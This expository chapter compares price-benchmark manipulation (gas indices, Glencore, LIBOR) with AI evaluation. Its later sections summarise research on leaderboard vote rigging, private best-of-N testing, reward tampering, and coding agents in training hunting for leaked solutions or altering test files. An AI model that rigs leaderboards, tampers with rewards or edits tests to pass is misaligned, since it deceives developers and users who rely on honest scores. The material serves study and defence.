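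Suppose a company makes four gas deals of equal size at $3.90, $3.95, $4.05 and $4.10 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), for an average of $4.00. A trader who wants a high index could report a fifth deal at $4.50 that never happened, which would raise the average to $4.10. Leaving out the two cheapest deals instead would raise it to $4.075 using only real deals. Similarly, an AI developer reports selectively when it tests ten versions of a model and announces only the best score.

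### What the gas traders sent in

Most large gas traders treated price reporting as a chore and often gave it to the newest employee. At Reliant and Aquila, traders passed a form around the trading floor each day and filled in prices for the places they knew. FERC's staff found that most of the large companies had no formal process for reporting.

Dynegy's traders falsified their reports to the two Platts newsletters in different ways. For the daily index in *Gas Daily*, they mostly inflated volumes, because larger deals counted for more. For the monthly index in *Inside FERC*, they chose an average and made up deals that produced it. One trader recalled taking a report to a manager, who said to double or triple the volume and shift the prices.

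Several companies later compared their reports with their own records.

| Company and desk | Reported deals compared | Exact match on price and volume |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, Salt Lake City (monthly reports) | Not stated | 92% |
| El Paso, West | 728 | about 80% |
| Duke, Salt Lake City (daily reports) | Not stated | 78% |
| CMS | 472 | 25% |
| El Paso, Northeast | 434 | 1.2% |
| El Paso, Mid-Continent | 522 | 1.0% |
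| El Paso, Gulf | 1,306 | 0.5% |

A mismatch does not prove an attempt to move the index. CMS blamed some of its mismatches on rounding and combining small deals. *Inside FERC* asked only for fixed-price deals from the last week of the month, and traders said that some places had none, so they made up deals to represent the market as they saw it. Reliant's traders agreed on a likely price range, and an analyst then invented deals that averaged to its midpoint. About 65 percent of these midpoints were within 1 percent of the midpoint of Reliant's real deals.

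El Paso's records are more incriminating. Before October 2000, its traders reported with what they called "book bias", giving high prices if the company gained from a high index and low prices if it gained from a low one. They reported accurately that October, then discussed whether to continue. Many traders and managers wanted to return to book bias, and the figures for the three worst desks suggest that they did.

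Platts looked for outliers, but traders knew this and made up plausible deals. At El Paso's three worst desks, 74 to 85 percent of the reported deals had a price within the recorded range but matched no real deal. Asking traders to name the counterparty was a better check. When an *Inside FERC* editor asked a Williams trader, the trader made up names, and the companies denied making the deals. Even this check can fail if two companies cooperate, and a Dynegy trader and a trader at another firm did arrange to report matching false deals.

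Selective reports were harder to catch. A Dynegy trader who wanted a lower price at Malin, a pipeline junction in Oregon, reported only deals at $12 to $12.50, while a trader at another company was trading at around $14. Michele Markey, who had run the teams that compiled *Gas Daily*'s prices, told a California Senate committee that traders commonly exaggerated volumes and prices, or reported nothing when disclosing their deals would have hurt them.

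The CFTC penalized companies for leaving real deals out of their reports as well as for making deals up. It fined Coral $30 million for reporting deals that never happened, altering others and omitting some real ones to move prices, according to the CFTC's announcement. Aquila paid $26.5 million for reporting invented and altered deals, the CFTC announced. El Paso paid $20 million, according to the CFTC's *El Paso Trading Unit Agrees to Pay $20 Million* (2003). When Williams and EnCana settled in 2003, the agency was investigating 18 more companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CFTC settles natural gas fixing charges against Williams, EnCana* (2003).

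### One deal, reported many times

Some traders reported real deals that other people had made. Nearly every gas trader watched EnronOnline, Enron's online market, and traders at Coral, Mirant and other companies passed on prices they saw there. Some presented the deals as their own. If ten traders report the same deal, a publisher that does not know who made it will count it ten times.

On 31 January 2001, *Gas Daily* reported 6.8 million MMBtu of trading at Topock, on California's border with Arizona. EnronOnline handled 2.2 million MMBtu that day, more than three quarters of it with one Reliant trader. FERC's staff suspected that much of the rest came from traders repeating what they had seen on EnronOnline's screen, but the staff could not check because the publisher refused to release its data.

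That Reliant trader also moved the price with real trades. On 24 days between November 2000 and June 2001, Reliant both bought and sold large amounts of gas on EnronOnline, and prices usually rose during its bursts of buying. This was profitable because Reliant had a private agreement with Enron to offset purchases against sales. The staff estimated that the average price in December 2000, $25.26, would have been about $8.54 lower without this trading, though estimates from their four models ranged from $7.17 to $10.56. Everyone who reported those prices increased Reliant's effect on the index.

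### Did the false reports cancel out?

Many traders said they had reported false prices only to offset other people's false prices. An Aquila trader compared this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, because everyone would have been better off with an accurate index, but each trader did better by lying whatever the others did. AEP's traders gave the same defence, but when the company asked whether they had ever reported anything they knew would hurt their own positions, they said no.

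The staff called it preposterous that traders could guess the size of everyone else's lies and cancel them exactly. They also noted that several of the largest companies in southern California bought gas at fixed prices and resold it at the index price, so they all gained from a high index. From October 2000 to June 2001, six large companies bought fixed-price gas for an average of 30 cents per MMBtu less than the index, although the index was supposed to reflect such deals. In December 2000, they bought at 78 cents below the index and sold at 30 cents above it, so part of the gap was probably an ordinary dealer's margin.

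### Glencore's bids for fuel oil

Oil traders can influence a published price without telling the publisher anything false. Platts assesses several fuel-oil prices each day from bids and offers that companies submit during a 30- to 45-minute window. In May 2022, the commodities company Glencore pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate two of these prices, for fuel oil at Los Angeles and Houston. The Department of Justice's charge, *United States of America v. Glencore Ltd* (2022), covers conduct from 2011 to 2019.

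Glencore's employees repeatedly raised their bids during the window when the company had contracts to sell oil at the Platts price, and repeatedly lowered their offers when it was due to buy. In August 2016, for example, Glencore had agreed to buy more than 45,000 tonnes at a price based on the Los Angeles assessment over five days. On each of those days, an employee lowered Glencore's offers more than 40 times.

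In November 2012, Glencore had contracts on at least 8.7 million barrels that would gain from a higher Houston price. Its traders submitted several bids that month but no offers, and raised the bids more than 700 times. Prosecutors put the gain at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If all the contracts settled against that month's assessments, a gain of that size means the average price rose by at most about 11 cents a barrel.

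Glencore seems to have been willing to trade at the prices it bid. The CFTC counted 59 cargo purchases that month, according to Mining Weekly's *Glencore’s oil-price rigging puts spotlight back on benchmarks*, so the bids were more like HSBC's sales at the currency fix than the fake loan offers that brokers made for Trader A. But JD Supra's *Glencore's Commodity Trading Fraud* describes how Glencore also sent Platts misleading or "cherrypicked" information outside the window, some of which may have been true but incomplete.

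Prosecutors said that Glencore and a subsidiary gained more than $85 million from the Los Angeles price and $23 million from the Houston one. A joint venture with another trading firm made another $70 million, which the two sides split equally. Glencore's total share was about $143 million, close to the $144 million it agreed to forfeit on top of a criminal fine of over $341 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Glencore Entered Guilty Pleas*.

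### Reporting everything or nothing

In March 2003, FERC's staff recommended requiring companies to give publishers complete and accurate information as a condition of selling gas and power at market prices. The commission instead chose a voluntary system that July, but a company that chose to report had to include every fixed-price deal with an unrelated company, even deals that hurt its position. Reporting companies also had to have a public code of conduct, report through a department that did no trading, cooperate in correcting errors, and keep records for later checks (FERC, 2022).

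In return, companies that followed the standards got a "safe harbour", meaning FERC would presume that their reports were accurate and in good faith unless somebody showed otherwise. FERC (2003) presented this as a way to restore confidence and give companies regulatory certainty. Publishers also had standards to meet. They were to match each reported purchase with the corresponding sale, publish the volume and number of deals behind each price, and hire an independent auditor every year.

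Matching purchases with sales helps a publisher detect omissions. If one company leaves out a deal at an awkward price, the deal will still appear in the other company's report, provided that company reports too.

The standards changed how companies reported. FERC's November 2004 order, *Price Discovery in Natural Gas and Electric Markets*, compares surveys from before the policy with surveys from March 2004. The share of companies that reported through a department independent of trading rose from 33 to 63 percent, and the share with an annual independent review rose from 5 to 58 percent. These figures rely on the companies' own answers, but publishers also received more data. Platts said the number of deals in its daily gas survey had doubled between November 2002 and May 2004. Some gas users still wanted compulsory reporting to a single body, but another group of industrial users "vehemently"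 opposed it, and FERC kept the voluntary system.

IOSCO's 2012 principles took a similar approach to oil. Under them, a price reporting agency should give completed deals priority over bids and offers, and explain how far each assessment relied on judgement. It should also have an outside auditor check its compliance every year, and encourage companies to submit all their relevant data. Glencore's conduct in the Houston market still continued until 2019. Giving priority to completed deals would not necessarily have stopped a company that was also buying cargoes.

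### An index with fewer reporters

By March 2003, several companies, including El Paso, Reliant, Williams and BP, had stopped reporting prices in response to the gas scandal. FERC's staff had found that BP, unlike the other companies they questioned, had formal controls on its reports, so the index lost a careful reporter along with some dishonest ones.

Reporting recovered for a few years, then fell again. FERC estimated that the volume of fixed-price gas deals reported to publishers dropped by about 58 percent from 2010 to 2020. Over the same period, the share of gas traded at index prices rose from 68 to 82 percent. By 2020, at most 18 percent of trading could help set index prices, and companies reported only some of that.

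Cornerstone Research's *Characteristics of U.S. Natural Gas Transactions* (2025) used the annual forms that large gas traders file with FERC. In 2024, about 12 percent of the filers reported deals to publishers, for themselves or an affiliate. They accounted for 29 percent of the fixed-price volume that companies could have reported, down from over 62 percent in 2008.

Fewer reporters also make an index easier to distort. If all the reports had gone into one index, a reporting company with 5 percent of eligible trading would have supplied about 8 percent of the reported volume in 2008 and about 17 percent in 2024. Omissions are also harder to detect, because the other side of a deal is less likely to report it. That chance fell from about 62 to 29 percent between those years, assuming companies choose their trading partners without regard to who reports.

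*Report highlights decline in US gas price reporting*, an article on Risk.net, mentions market changes and fear of regulatory risk as reasons for the decline. Companies that report pay for the staff and audits, while everyone who uses the index benefits. In 2022, FERC tried to lower the cost by letting companies report only their monthly deals and audit themselves every two years. The next year, 23 new companies began reporting, according to FERC (2025). The commission therefore dropped a plan to write its safe harbour policy into its regulations, but kept the policy itself. It said that it had not penalised anyone for an honest reporting error in more than two decades.

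The decline in reports somewhat overstates the loss of information, because some publishers now add trades directly from the Intercontinental Exchange, an electronic market. FERC's estimate excludes those trades. An exchange records every trade on its platform, so a company cannot omit one that went badly.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known public leaderboards, rates models by visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. It calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that developers also use to train reward models. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 percent of the time.

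*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covered. The leaderboard's rating formula assumes that published results are a fair sample, which they are not if a company hides its weaker ones. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

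Some of that gain could come from luck and some from real differences between the versions. With 3,000 votes per version, the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of ten identical versions would score about 10 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences, unless each version had received far fewer votes. Live tests on Chatbot Arena confirmed that a company could gain by submitting several identical models.

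LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find the version people liked best. It also argued that fresh votes after a model's release would correct a rating that started too high by luck. That is a good answer to the problem of luck if the published rating rests mainly on fresh votes. But a company that tests more versions also learns more about what the site's visitors like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may become fitted too closely to the style and subjects popular on the leaderboard, and fresh votes from the same visitors would not reveal this.

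In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena. The version that the public could download was different and ranked far lower when LMArena added it. The votes for the experimental version were real, but they were for a model that people could not get. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and that LMArena was updating its own policies.

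### The votes needed to move a model up

Voters can falsify a leaderboard without any help from its operator. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 comparisons against average opponents, and the next model is 5 points ahead. The first model needs to win 50.7 percent to catch up. If an attacker adds *n* votes, all in its favour, it catches up when

(5,000 + n) / (10,000 + n) = 0.507,

which takes roughly 150 votes.

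The attacker also has to find the model among the anonymous answers. If the site picks two of 100 models at random each time, a given model appears in one comparison out of 50, so 150 useful votes would require about 7,500 comparisons. Rui Min, Tianyu Pang and colleagues showed how to avoid most of that work in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). Because the formula rates all the models together, a vote between two other models can also help the target model, for example by lowering a rival's rating. In simulations with past votes, a few hundred false votes raised a model's rank.

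In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues correctly identified which model had written an answer more than 95 percent of the time. They estimated that an attacker could change the ranking with about a thousand votes. They worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, including limits on how fast one person can vote, bot checks and a login requirement. These make false votes harder to cast, but they do not help against a company that asks its own employees to vote.

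### Should developers publish every run?

The direct equivalent of FERC's rule would require a developer that publishes any score on an evaluation to publish all its scores on that evaluation, so it could not report only the best of ten results. This would be hard to enforce for tests that developers run on their own computers, because there is no second party who could report the test, as there is in a gas deal. Developers also run evaluations constantly during training, often on unfinished models or with faulty settings. A company could label unwelcome results as faulty runs, or practise on a very similar evaluation that the rule did not cover.

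A leaderboard that runs the tests itself is in a much better position because it already has every result, just as an exchange has a record of every trade. Chatbot Arena has a record of which versions each company submitted and how each one scored. It could publish all the scores, or at least the number of versions each company tried. To protect unreleased products, it could delay publishing the details for a few months, as LIBOR's administrator did with banks' submissions. It could also let a company choose a version using one set of votes and then calculate the published rating from a new set, which would remove the advantage of luck without revealing any failed versions.

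Stricter rules might lead some developers to leave, as many gas companies did. The risk is probably smaller for a leaderboard, because a high rank brings a developer publicity, whereas a gas company gained little from an honest report. But a developer that expects a low rank has less reason to stay. If enough weaker models disappeared, the leaderboard would make the field look better than it is, even if all the remaining ratings were accurate.

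For scores that developers measure themselves, a narrower rule would be easier to enforce than requiring them to publish every run. Before a final test, the developer would publish its setup and commit to a number of attempts and to publishing the result, whatever it was. An outside evaluator could run the test and keep the record. The developer could still experiment as much as it liked beforehand.

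## Separating those who report from those who are paid

In its 2003 standards, FERC asked gas companies to report prices through a department that did no trading, so that the people who filled in the reports would not profit from them. Banks and regulators tried the same remedy on LIBOR, and AI developers use versions of it when they decide who or what will score a model. Separation means that whoever produces a record gains nothing by distorting it. It can apply to roles, information, pay or institutions, and each kind leaves open a different way to manipulate the record.

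| What is separate | In a bank | In AI | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Submitters don't trade derivatives | A model doesn't score its own answers | A trader asks the submitter for a favour |
| Information | Submitters don't know what traders hold | A model can't see the answers or the grader | Hints travel with information the job requires |
| Pay | Submitters' bonuses don't depend on traders' profits | Training doesn't reward a grader for high scores | The employer still gains |
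| Institutions | A body with no position computes the reference | An outside group tests the model | The outsider needs the insider's money or permission |

One kind of separation, such as separating pay from profit, is rarely enough. The favour Barclays' traders wanted in March 2006 was worth at most $250,000 to the bank. If the submitter's bonus had been 1 percent of the derivatives desk's profit, he would have earned up to $2,500 by granting it. On a fixed salary he would have earned nothing extra, but the bank would still have gained up to $250,000, and a manager who wanted the money could have told him what to enter.

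### Traders who set their own rate

Before September 2009, UBS barely separated the people who submitted its LIBOR rates from the traders who profited from them. The short-term rates desk in Zurich chose the submissions in most currencies, while a London desk that traded longer-dated derivatives chose the dollar submissions until October 2008. Both desks made significant profits on contracts that settled against LIBOR, so submitters knew which figure would be profitable without being told. When other traders did ask for a particular figure, a single request could stay in effect for weeks. In January 2007, the manager overseeing the yen submissions answered one request with "standing order, sir".

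The British Bankers' Association said in June 2008 that submissions had to come from staff who managed a bank's cash, not its derivatives. UBS reviewed its dollar submissions that summer, but gave the analysis to the trader who had made them. He reported no link between the submissions and the bank's trading positions, and didn't mention that he had turned down another trader's request for a favour during the months he was checking. UBS then put four managers in charge of the integrity of the process, all of whom knew about the manipulation, according to the FSA.

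A regulator's enquiry in June 2009 prompted another review, and this time UBS's lawyers asked whether traders should set submissions at all. On 1 September the bank gave the job to its asset and liability management group (ALM), whose submitters were not traders. It moved EURIBOR submissions there in October.

### "Market colour"

Traders use the term "market colour" for informal news, such as who is borrowing and which way rates seem to be going. A submitter with no recent loans as a guide needs some of it. In December 2009, UBS issued new procedures telling ALM's submitters to consider general market information and sentiment from the short-term desk, which had made the submissions until that September. UBS did not tell its traders that it was wrong to try to move LIBOR for profit, and it took no steps to keep requests for particular submissions out of the news they passed on.

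A June 2010 chat shows how this worked. A trader who used to make the submissions asked a manager whether the manager had a position that depended on that day's six-month rate, then said he was going to set it one basis point higher. The manager said he thought the trader no longer set the rate. The trader agreed, but said he told ALM whether he thought it should go higher or lower, "Not the actual rate".

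A trader's remark that six-month money is getting more expensive might be honest. To judge whether it was biased, ALM would have needed to know what the trader stood to gain. Submitters are not supposed to know this, so that they don't favour a trader's position, but this also leaves them unable to discount advice that favours it. Somebody else who can see both the advice and the positions, such as a compliance officer, has to compare them.

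The FSA documented at least 15 plainly improper communications after the split, involving at least ten people, four of them managers. Over the full six years it counted more than 900 requests to UBS's own submitters, or roughly 16 a month before the split and one a month after it. The split probably explains some of the drop, but Trader A's last big campaign had also ended by then, and requests that look like market news are harder for investigators to count.

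Moving the job to ALM also replaced one conflict of interest with another. ALM's submitters didn't gain from swaps, but they worked for a department that wanted the bank to look healthy. During the financial crisis, ALM and the bank's treasury had passed down orders about LIBOR. In August 2007 a manager advised colleagues to "err on the low side" to protect the bank's reputation, and said trading profits were a secondary priority for the time being. In April 2008 UBS submitted 2.71 percent for three-month dollars while it was paying investors 2.81 percent on its own short-term debt. A manager who noticed the gap expected trouble from the treasury if UBS became the highest bank on the panel. UBS moved its submissions towards its real costs for two weeks that June, then went back to the middle of the panel because no other bank seemed to be doing the same.

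### Why the cash desk could not trace its sources

The bankers' committee that ran LIBOR had considered a much stricter barrier. Its draft terms in 2008 said that a bank must not set its rate using information from anyone outside the area that managed its cash. UBS's lawyers objected in July and again in October, arguing that a cash desk could not, in practice, analyse the source of all the information behind its honest view of the bank's borrowing costs. The committee accepted their alternative, which made the cash desk fully responsible for the rate and barred anyone else from unduly influencing it.

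The objection was reasonable. A submitter who thinks the right figure is 4.40 percent may be combining a broker's forecast, a price on a screen, a customer's remark and something a colleague said at lunch. The forecast might itself reflect what a trader told the broker, as happened when Trader A's brokers doctored their forecasts. A submitter who followed the draft literally would have had to ignore most of the bank's information about the market.

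UBS was not a neutral adviser, since several of its managers knew that the bank was manipulating its own submissions. The new wording was also harder to enforce. An auditor can check phone and chat records to see whether a trader sent a submitter information, but to establish undue influence, the auditor has to work out what the submitter would have entered otherwise. A compromise rule might have allowed market news but banned suggested rates and any mention of positions. Even that rule would not have stopped the trader who told ALM only whether to go higher or lower.

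### Rabobank's shared desks

In October 2013 the FCA fined the Dutch bank Rabobank £105 million over LIBOR. Rabobank had merged its cash and short-term derivatives desks in 2004. Its LIBOR submitters borrowed money for the bank but also traded derivatives for profit, and they sat among other derivatives traders. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* describes a senior dollar trader who shouted his requests for LIBOR submissions across the desk.

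Investigators found at least 508 documented requests to Rabobank's submitters between May 2005 and November 2010, including 384 about yen and 112 about dollars. Shouted requests left no record, so the dollar count is probably a larger underestimate than the yen count, because the most active yen trader worked in Tokyo and had to write or phone.

Some submitters also traded, so they could skew a rate without a request from anyone else. In September 2007 a dollar submitter told a colleague that he had submitted a low three-month rate because he had a trade of his own that would gain from it. A ban on messages between traders and submitters can't prevent this, so the bank has to stop submitters from trading.

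Moving submitters away from traders did not protect the yen rate. In January 2009 Rabobank moved most of its submissions from London to Utrecht, which put them even further from its dominant traders in some currencies, but managers told the yen submitters to seek market colour from traders with expertise in yen. Some submitters understood this as an order to enter whatever the traders suggested. That spring, one of them explained the practice to the bank's internal auditors and gave them an email in which the Tokyo trader listed figures for eight maturities. The auditors recorded it in their working papers but did not warn senior management. They were independent, since they held no swaps and had no reason to hide anything, but they were auditing something else and failed to follow it up.

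After the CFTC asked Rabobank to investigate its dollar submissions, a senior manager told submitters on 30 November 2010 that traders should not be giving them rates. The same day, the Tokyo trader asked a broker to get other banks to lower their yen submissions. Two weeks later, he told a broker that he had been setting Rabobank's LIBOR until the ban. At least one Rabobank trader had been using brokers since May 2009, so the practice predated the ban, and the ban did not stop it.

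The FCA found no documented attempts at Rabobank after January 2011, about a year and a half before the bank separated its submitters from its traders. Rabobank told the regulator in March 2011 that its arrangements were "fit for purpose", but it did nothing about the seating until July 2012 and did not ban its submitters from trading derivatives for profit until that August. The investigation and the warning to submitters therefore explain the lack of later documented attempts better than separation does. People who sat together could also still have made requests aloud.

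Deutsche Bank had similar problems to Rabobank. The CFTC found that a senior manager there sat with the traders and encouraged them to share their positions, and that a yen derivatives trader was at times responsible for the bank's submissions.

### The rules after 2012

The British government responded to the Barclays settlement by asking Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review LIBOR. The Wheatley Review, published in September 2012, recommended keeping the rate but making both its administration and the submissions regulated activities. It also called for a code of conduct covering the use of trades to support submissions, banks' internal controls, record-keeping and regular outside audits.

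Submitting to LIBOR became a regulated activity in Britain in April 2013. Each panel bank then had to manage its conflicts of interest, keep records and name a manager who answered to the regulator for its submissions. Before this, the banks' own trade association had set the rules about who could submit.

The European Union's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires more kinds of separation. Submitters to interest-rate benchmarks must work in a different place from interest-rate derivatives traders. Banks must control communication between the two groups and remove any direct link between submitters' pay and the revenues of colleagues whose interests might conflict with honest reporting. The seating rule would have stopped the Ambassador, but it would have made little difference to a trader already in Tokyo, so the controls on communication matter more.

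It is hard to tell how well these rules worked. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues found that signs of manipulation in LIBOR submissions disappeared after investigations began in 2010, three years before the British rules took effect. Large fines, prosecutions and the later switch to trade-based submissions also came within a few years of one another. The evidence from UBS and Rabobank does show that splitting the roles is not enough on its own. Under both the British and the European rules, banks still had a stake in the numbers they reported, because their own contracts depended on them. For dollar contracts, only the replacement rates removed that stake, because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York computes SOFR from other people's trades.

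### Judging an action the agent did not take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same action can both do the work and affect how that work is judged. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) trace the problem to the agent learning how good a situation is only by being in it. They imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot learns about the shower only from the broken sensor, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

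Their solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the value of one situation while it is in another. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth either 0 or 1, and the sensor may be faulty in at most one of them. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, but they could both be 0, if the second reading is false, or both be 1, if the first is. An agent with decoupled feedback gets a report on both rooms from each room. If both reports are "0 and 1", they must be correct, because they could only be wrong if the sensor were faulty in both rooms.

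More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest number of places that could be corrupt. With more than 2*q* reports, the correct ones are always the majority. The proof assumes that the agent can reach all these places and that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which situation it is observing. Without some limit on corruption, no method works, because an agent can't distinguish a world where every report is true from one where they are all false in a consistent way. LIBOR's averaging had the same problem when many banks had the same reason to submit low figures.

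*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The supervisor honestly scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but if the agent tampers, every score recorded at that step rises by 10.

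| | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Judge a separately drawn action | (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |

Tampering scores much higher than working under the ordinary method. Under the decoupled method, the extra 10 points are equally likely to go to a question about working or one about tampering, so they raise both averages by 5. Working therefore keeps the 1-point lead it has under honest scoring.

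The same thing follows from the training formula. If the agent asks about action *k*, the supervisor's honest score is δ(*k*) and tampering adds *c*, the change in the parameters is proportional to

(δ(*k*) + *c*) × ∇ log π(*k*).

Because *k* and *c* are independent, the average contribution of *c* is E[*c*] × E[∇ log π(*k*)]. The second factor is always zero, since the probabilities of the actions must add up to one and training can't raise them all at once. The tampering therefore doesn't push the agent in any direction on average, although it can make individual updates noisier.

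This depends on tampering raising all scores by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose the tampering adds 10 points only when the question is about tampering. An agent that tampers half the time would then see an average of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so training would favour tampering. If it tampers only 5 percent of the time, the average for tampering falls to 0.5, and training would favour working. The two averages are equal when the agent tampers 10 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method could remain safe in practice for a similar reason, as long as tampering stays rare, but they did not prove it.

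The supervisor also has a harder job. The agent aims only for immediate approval, so the supervisor has to imagine the long-term consequences of an action that nobody carried out and account for them in the score.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where an agent can move the blocks that store its reward. They used the task with small apples and a large apple behind a locked door, and counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

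| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
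| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradients are two common families of training algorithm. The last row gives a baseline for comparison, since an agent with nothing to gain still knocked a block out of place in 6 percent of episodes. The better of the two decoupled agents matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from immediate approval, which gives the agent no reason to seek future chances to tamper. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

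The supervisor did not try to detect or punish tampering, so the result did not depend on detection. But the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. A human supervisor would be slower and make more mistakes, and the agents needed roughly 100 million steps of experience.

Decoupling would help less with a language model that misleads the grader through its answers. A persuasive but false argument raises only the score of the answer that contains it, and the proof excludes this case. The method is better suited to a model that can interfere with the scoring from outside the answer, for example by changing a file of scores or putting its user in a generous mood.

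### Keeping answers and graders out of reach

Developers of coding models more often rely on isolation, which separates the model from information that would let it score without doing the work. The Qwen Team (2026) found in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* that this isolation needed fixing during training. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, was training a model to fix bugs from real software projects whose solutions were already public. It removed the traces of those solutions that such environments are known to leak, but in the later stages of reinforcement learning, as the model became more capable, agents started looking for other ways to reach the solutions.

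Cutting off the internet would have solved most of this, but the agents needed it to install software and read documentation. As with market colour, useful and forbidden information arrive through the same channel. The team instead used a rule to block requests that looked like attempts to retrieve a solution and to tell the agent what it may not do. After reading some of the agents' attempts, the team concluded that it had "effectively eliminated" the behaviour. It did not say how many it read, and a rule that recognises known patterns could miss a new one, as the original protections did.

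The average number of steps the model took per task rose from 50 to 130 during training with the block in place. The Qwen team interprets this as an emerging ability to do longer tasks. Easy access to solutions might have prevented it, because a model that can copy a fix gets the same reward without practising.

*SWE-Master* (2026) provides some evidence on what a model learns behind such a barrier. Its researchers blocked access to solutions while the model imitated examples and during reinforcement learning. When they later lifted the block for a test, the model's score fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to exploit the access, so trying to do so worked less well than solving the problem. The drop was small and could have other causes, but a model that had learned to copy would probably have improved.

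Both the answers and the grader need protection. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents recovered existing solutions in both training and evaluations. The researchers removed the leaked copies, then isolated the test files and restored the originals, so that an agent's changes to them could not affect the final score. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent to leave the tests alone, because it works even if the agent edits them.

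### When judge and judged are the same model

Developers often have one copy of a model check another copy's work, because this is cheap and the model is usually the most capable one they have. The roles are nominally separate, since one copy writes the answer and the other scores it, perhaps without seeing who wrote it.

But both copies have learned the same things, including the same mistakes. If a model believes that a certain medicine is safe during pregnancy when it isn't, its copy will mark the false statement as correct. This can happen without any communication between them or any motive. Information barriers do little here, because the writer can predict what the judge will accept from what it would accept itself. The writer is more like Rabobank's dollar submitter, who knew his own trading position, than a trader who had to ask somebody else. The judge is also biased toward its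 own model's answers, even when other answers are equally good.

The Qwen team's method for producing tests shows how the problem can get into a training reward. For simpler programming tasks, the team had its own models write several candidate tests and several solutions, and kept the tests on which most of the solutions agreed. This is an easy way to remove random errors. But if eight out of ten solutions misread the instructions and use the same wrong date format, the vote will keep a test that requires the wrong format, and training will then penalise the two solutions that got it right.

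Reward in AI training is the counterpart of pay. If a developer trains one set of parameters both to answer and to judge, and rewards high scores in both roles, the easiest way for the model to raise its scores is to judge more leniently. The developer can avoid this by rewarding the judge only for agreeing with human experts or with tests that run the work. Freezing the judge also removes its incentive to be lenient, but the answering model can then learn to exploit the judge's fixed errors, as in the Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues describe.

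A judge from another developer may still share some of these errors, so the useful measure is how often the two models make the same mistake on questions with known answers. If each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 percent. If both are wrong on 8 percent, the second model adds very little as a check on the first.

### Who pays an evaluator and who lets it in

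An outside evaluator is a separate institution from the developer, but a developer that hires one becomes its customer. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 for a test and hopes to run ten more for the same developer. If a harsh report has a one-in-five chance of ending the relationship, writing one costs the evaluator an expected $400,000 in future fees, twice what the test pays. Fixing the fee for each test in advance doesn't remove this incentive to soften reports. Public funding would remove it, as would a common fund that collects from all developers and assigns the evaluators itself.

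Even a well-funded evaluator can depend on a developer for access. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI let their researchers into its offices for six days. Where access is voluntary, a developer can choose how long an evaluator stays, which version of a model it tests and which records it sees, and can decline to invite it back. This can give the evaluator a reason to soften its criticism. The evaluator is in a stronger position if the developer has agreed in advance to let it choose its own tests, publish without approval and check that the model it tested is the one the public gets. The confusion over Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena shows why that check matters.

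Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from developers. If they send the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them and train a later model on them. Running the model on the evaluator's computers protects the questions but exposes the model to theft. A third party could host both, or the developer could agree not to keep the questions, but then the evaluator would need a way to verify that the developer hasn't kept them.

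A legal right to information would make an evaluator less dependent on goodwill, though Rabobank's case suggests that the right helps little unless someone uses it to check what they are told. In February 2011 the FSA used its authority to ask about the bank's controls. The bank replied that its controls were fit for purpose, while the people who submitted its rates were still free to trade on those rates.

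## Surveillance and penalties

Moving LIBOR submissions away from traders did not remove a bank's own stake in the rate, so somebody still had to look for manipulation and punish it. From August 2008, UBS required managers to compare its submissions each week with its average cost of funds, the published rate or both, and to explain any large gap in an "exception report" to the compliance department. The FSA called this senior management's main tool for spotting problems with submissions, and found that it never caught any manipulation.

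### A ten-basis-point alarm

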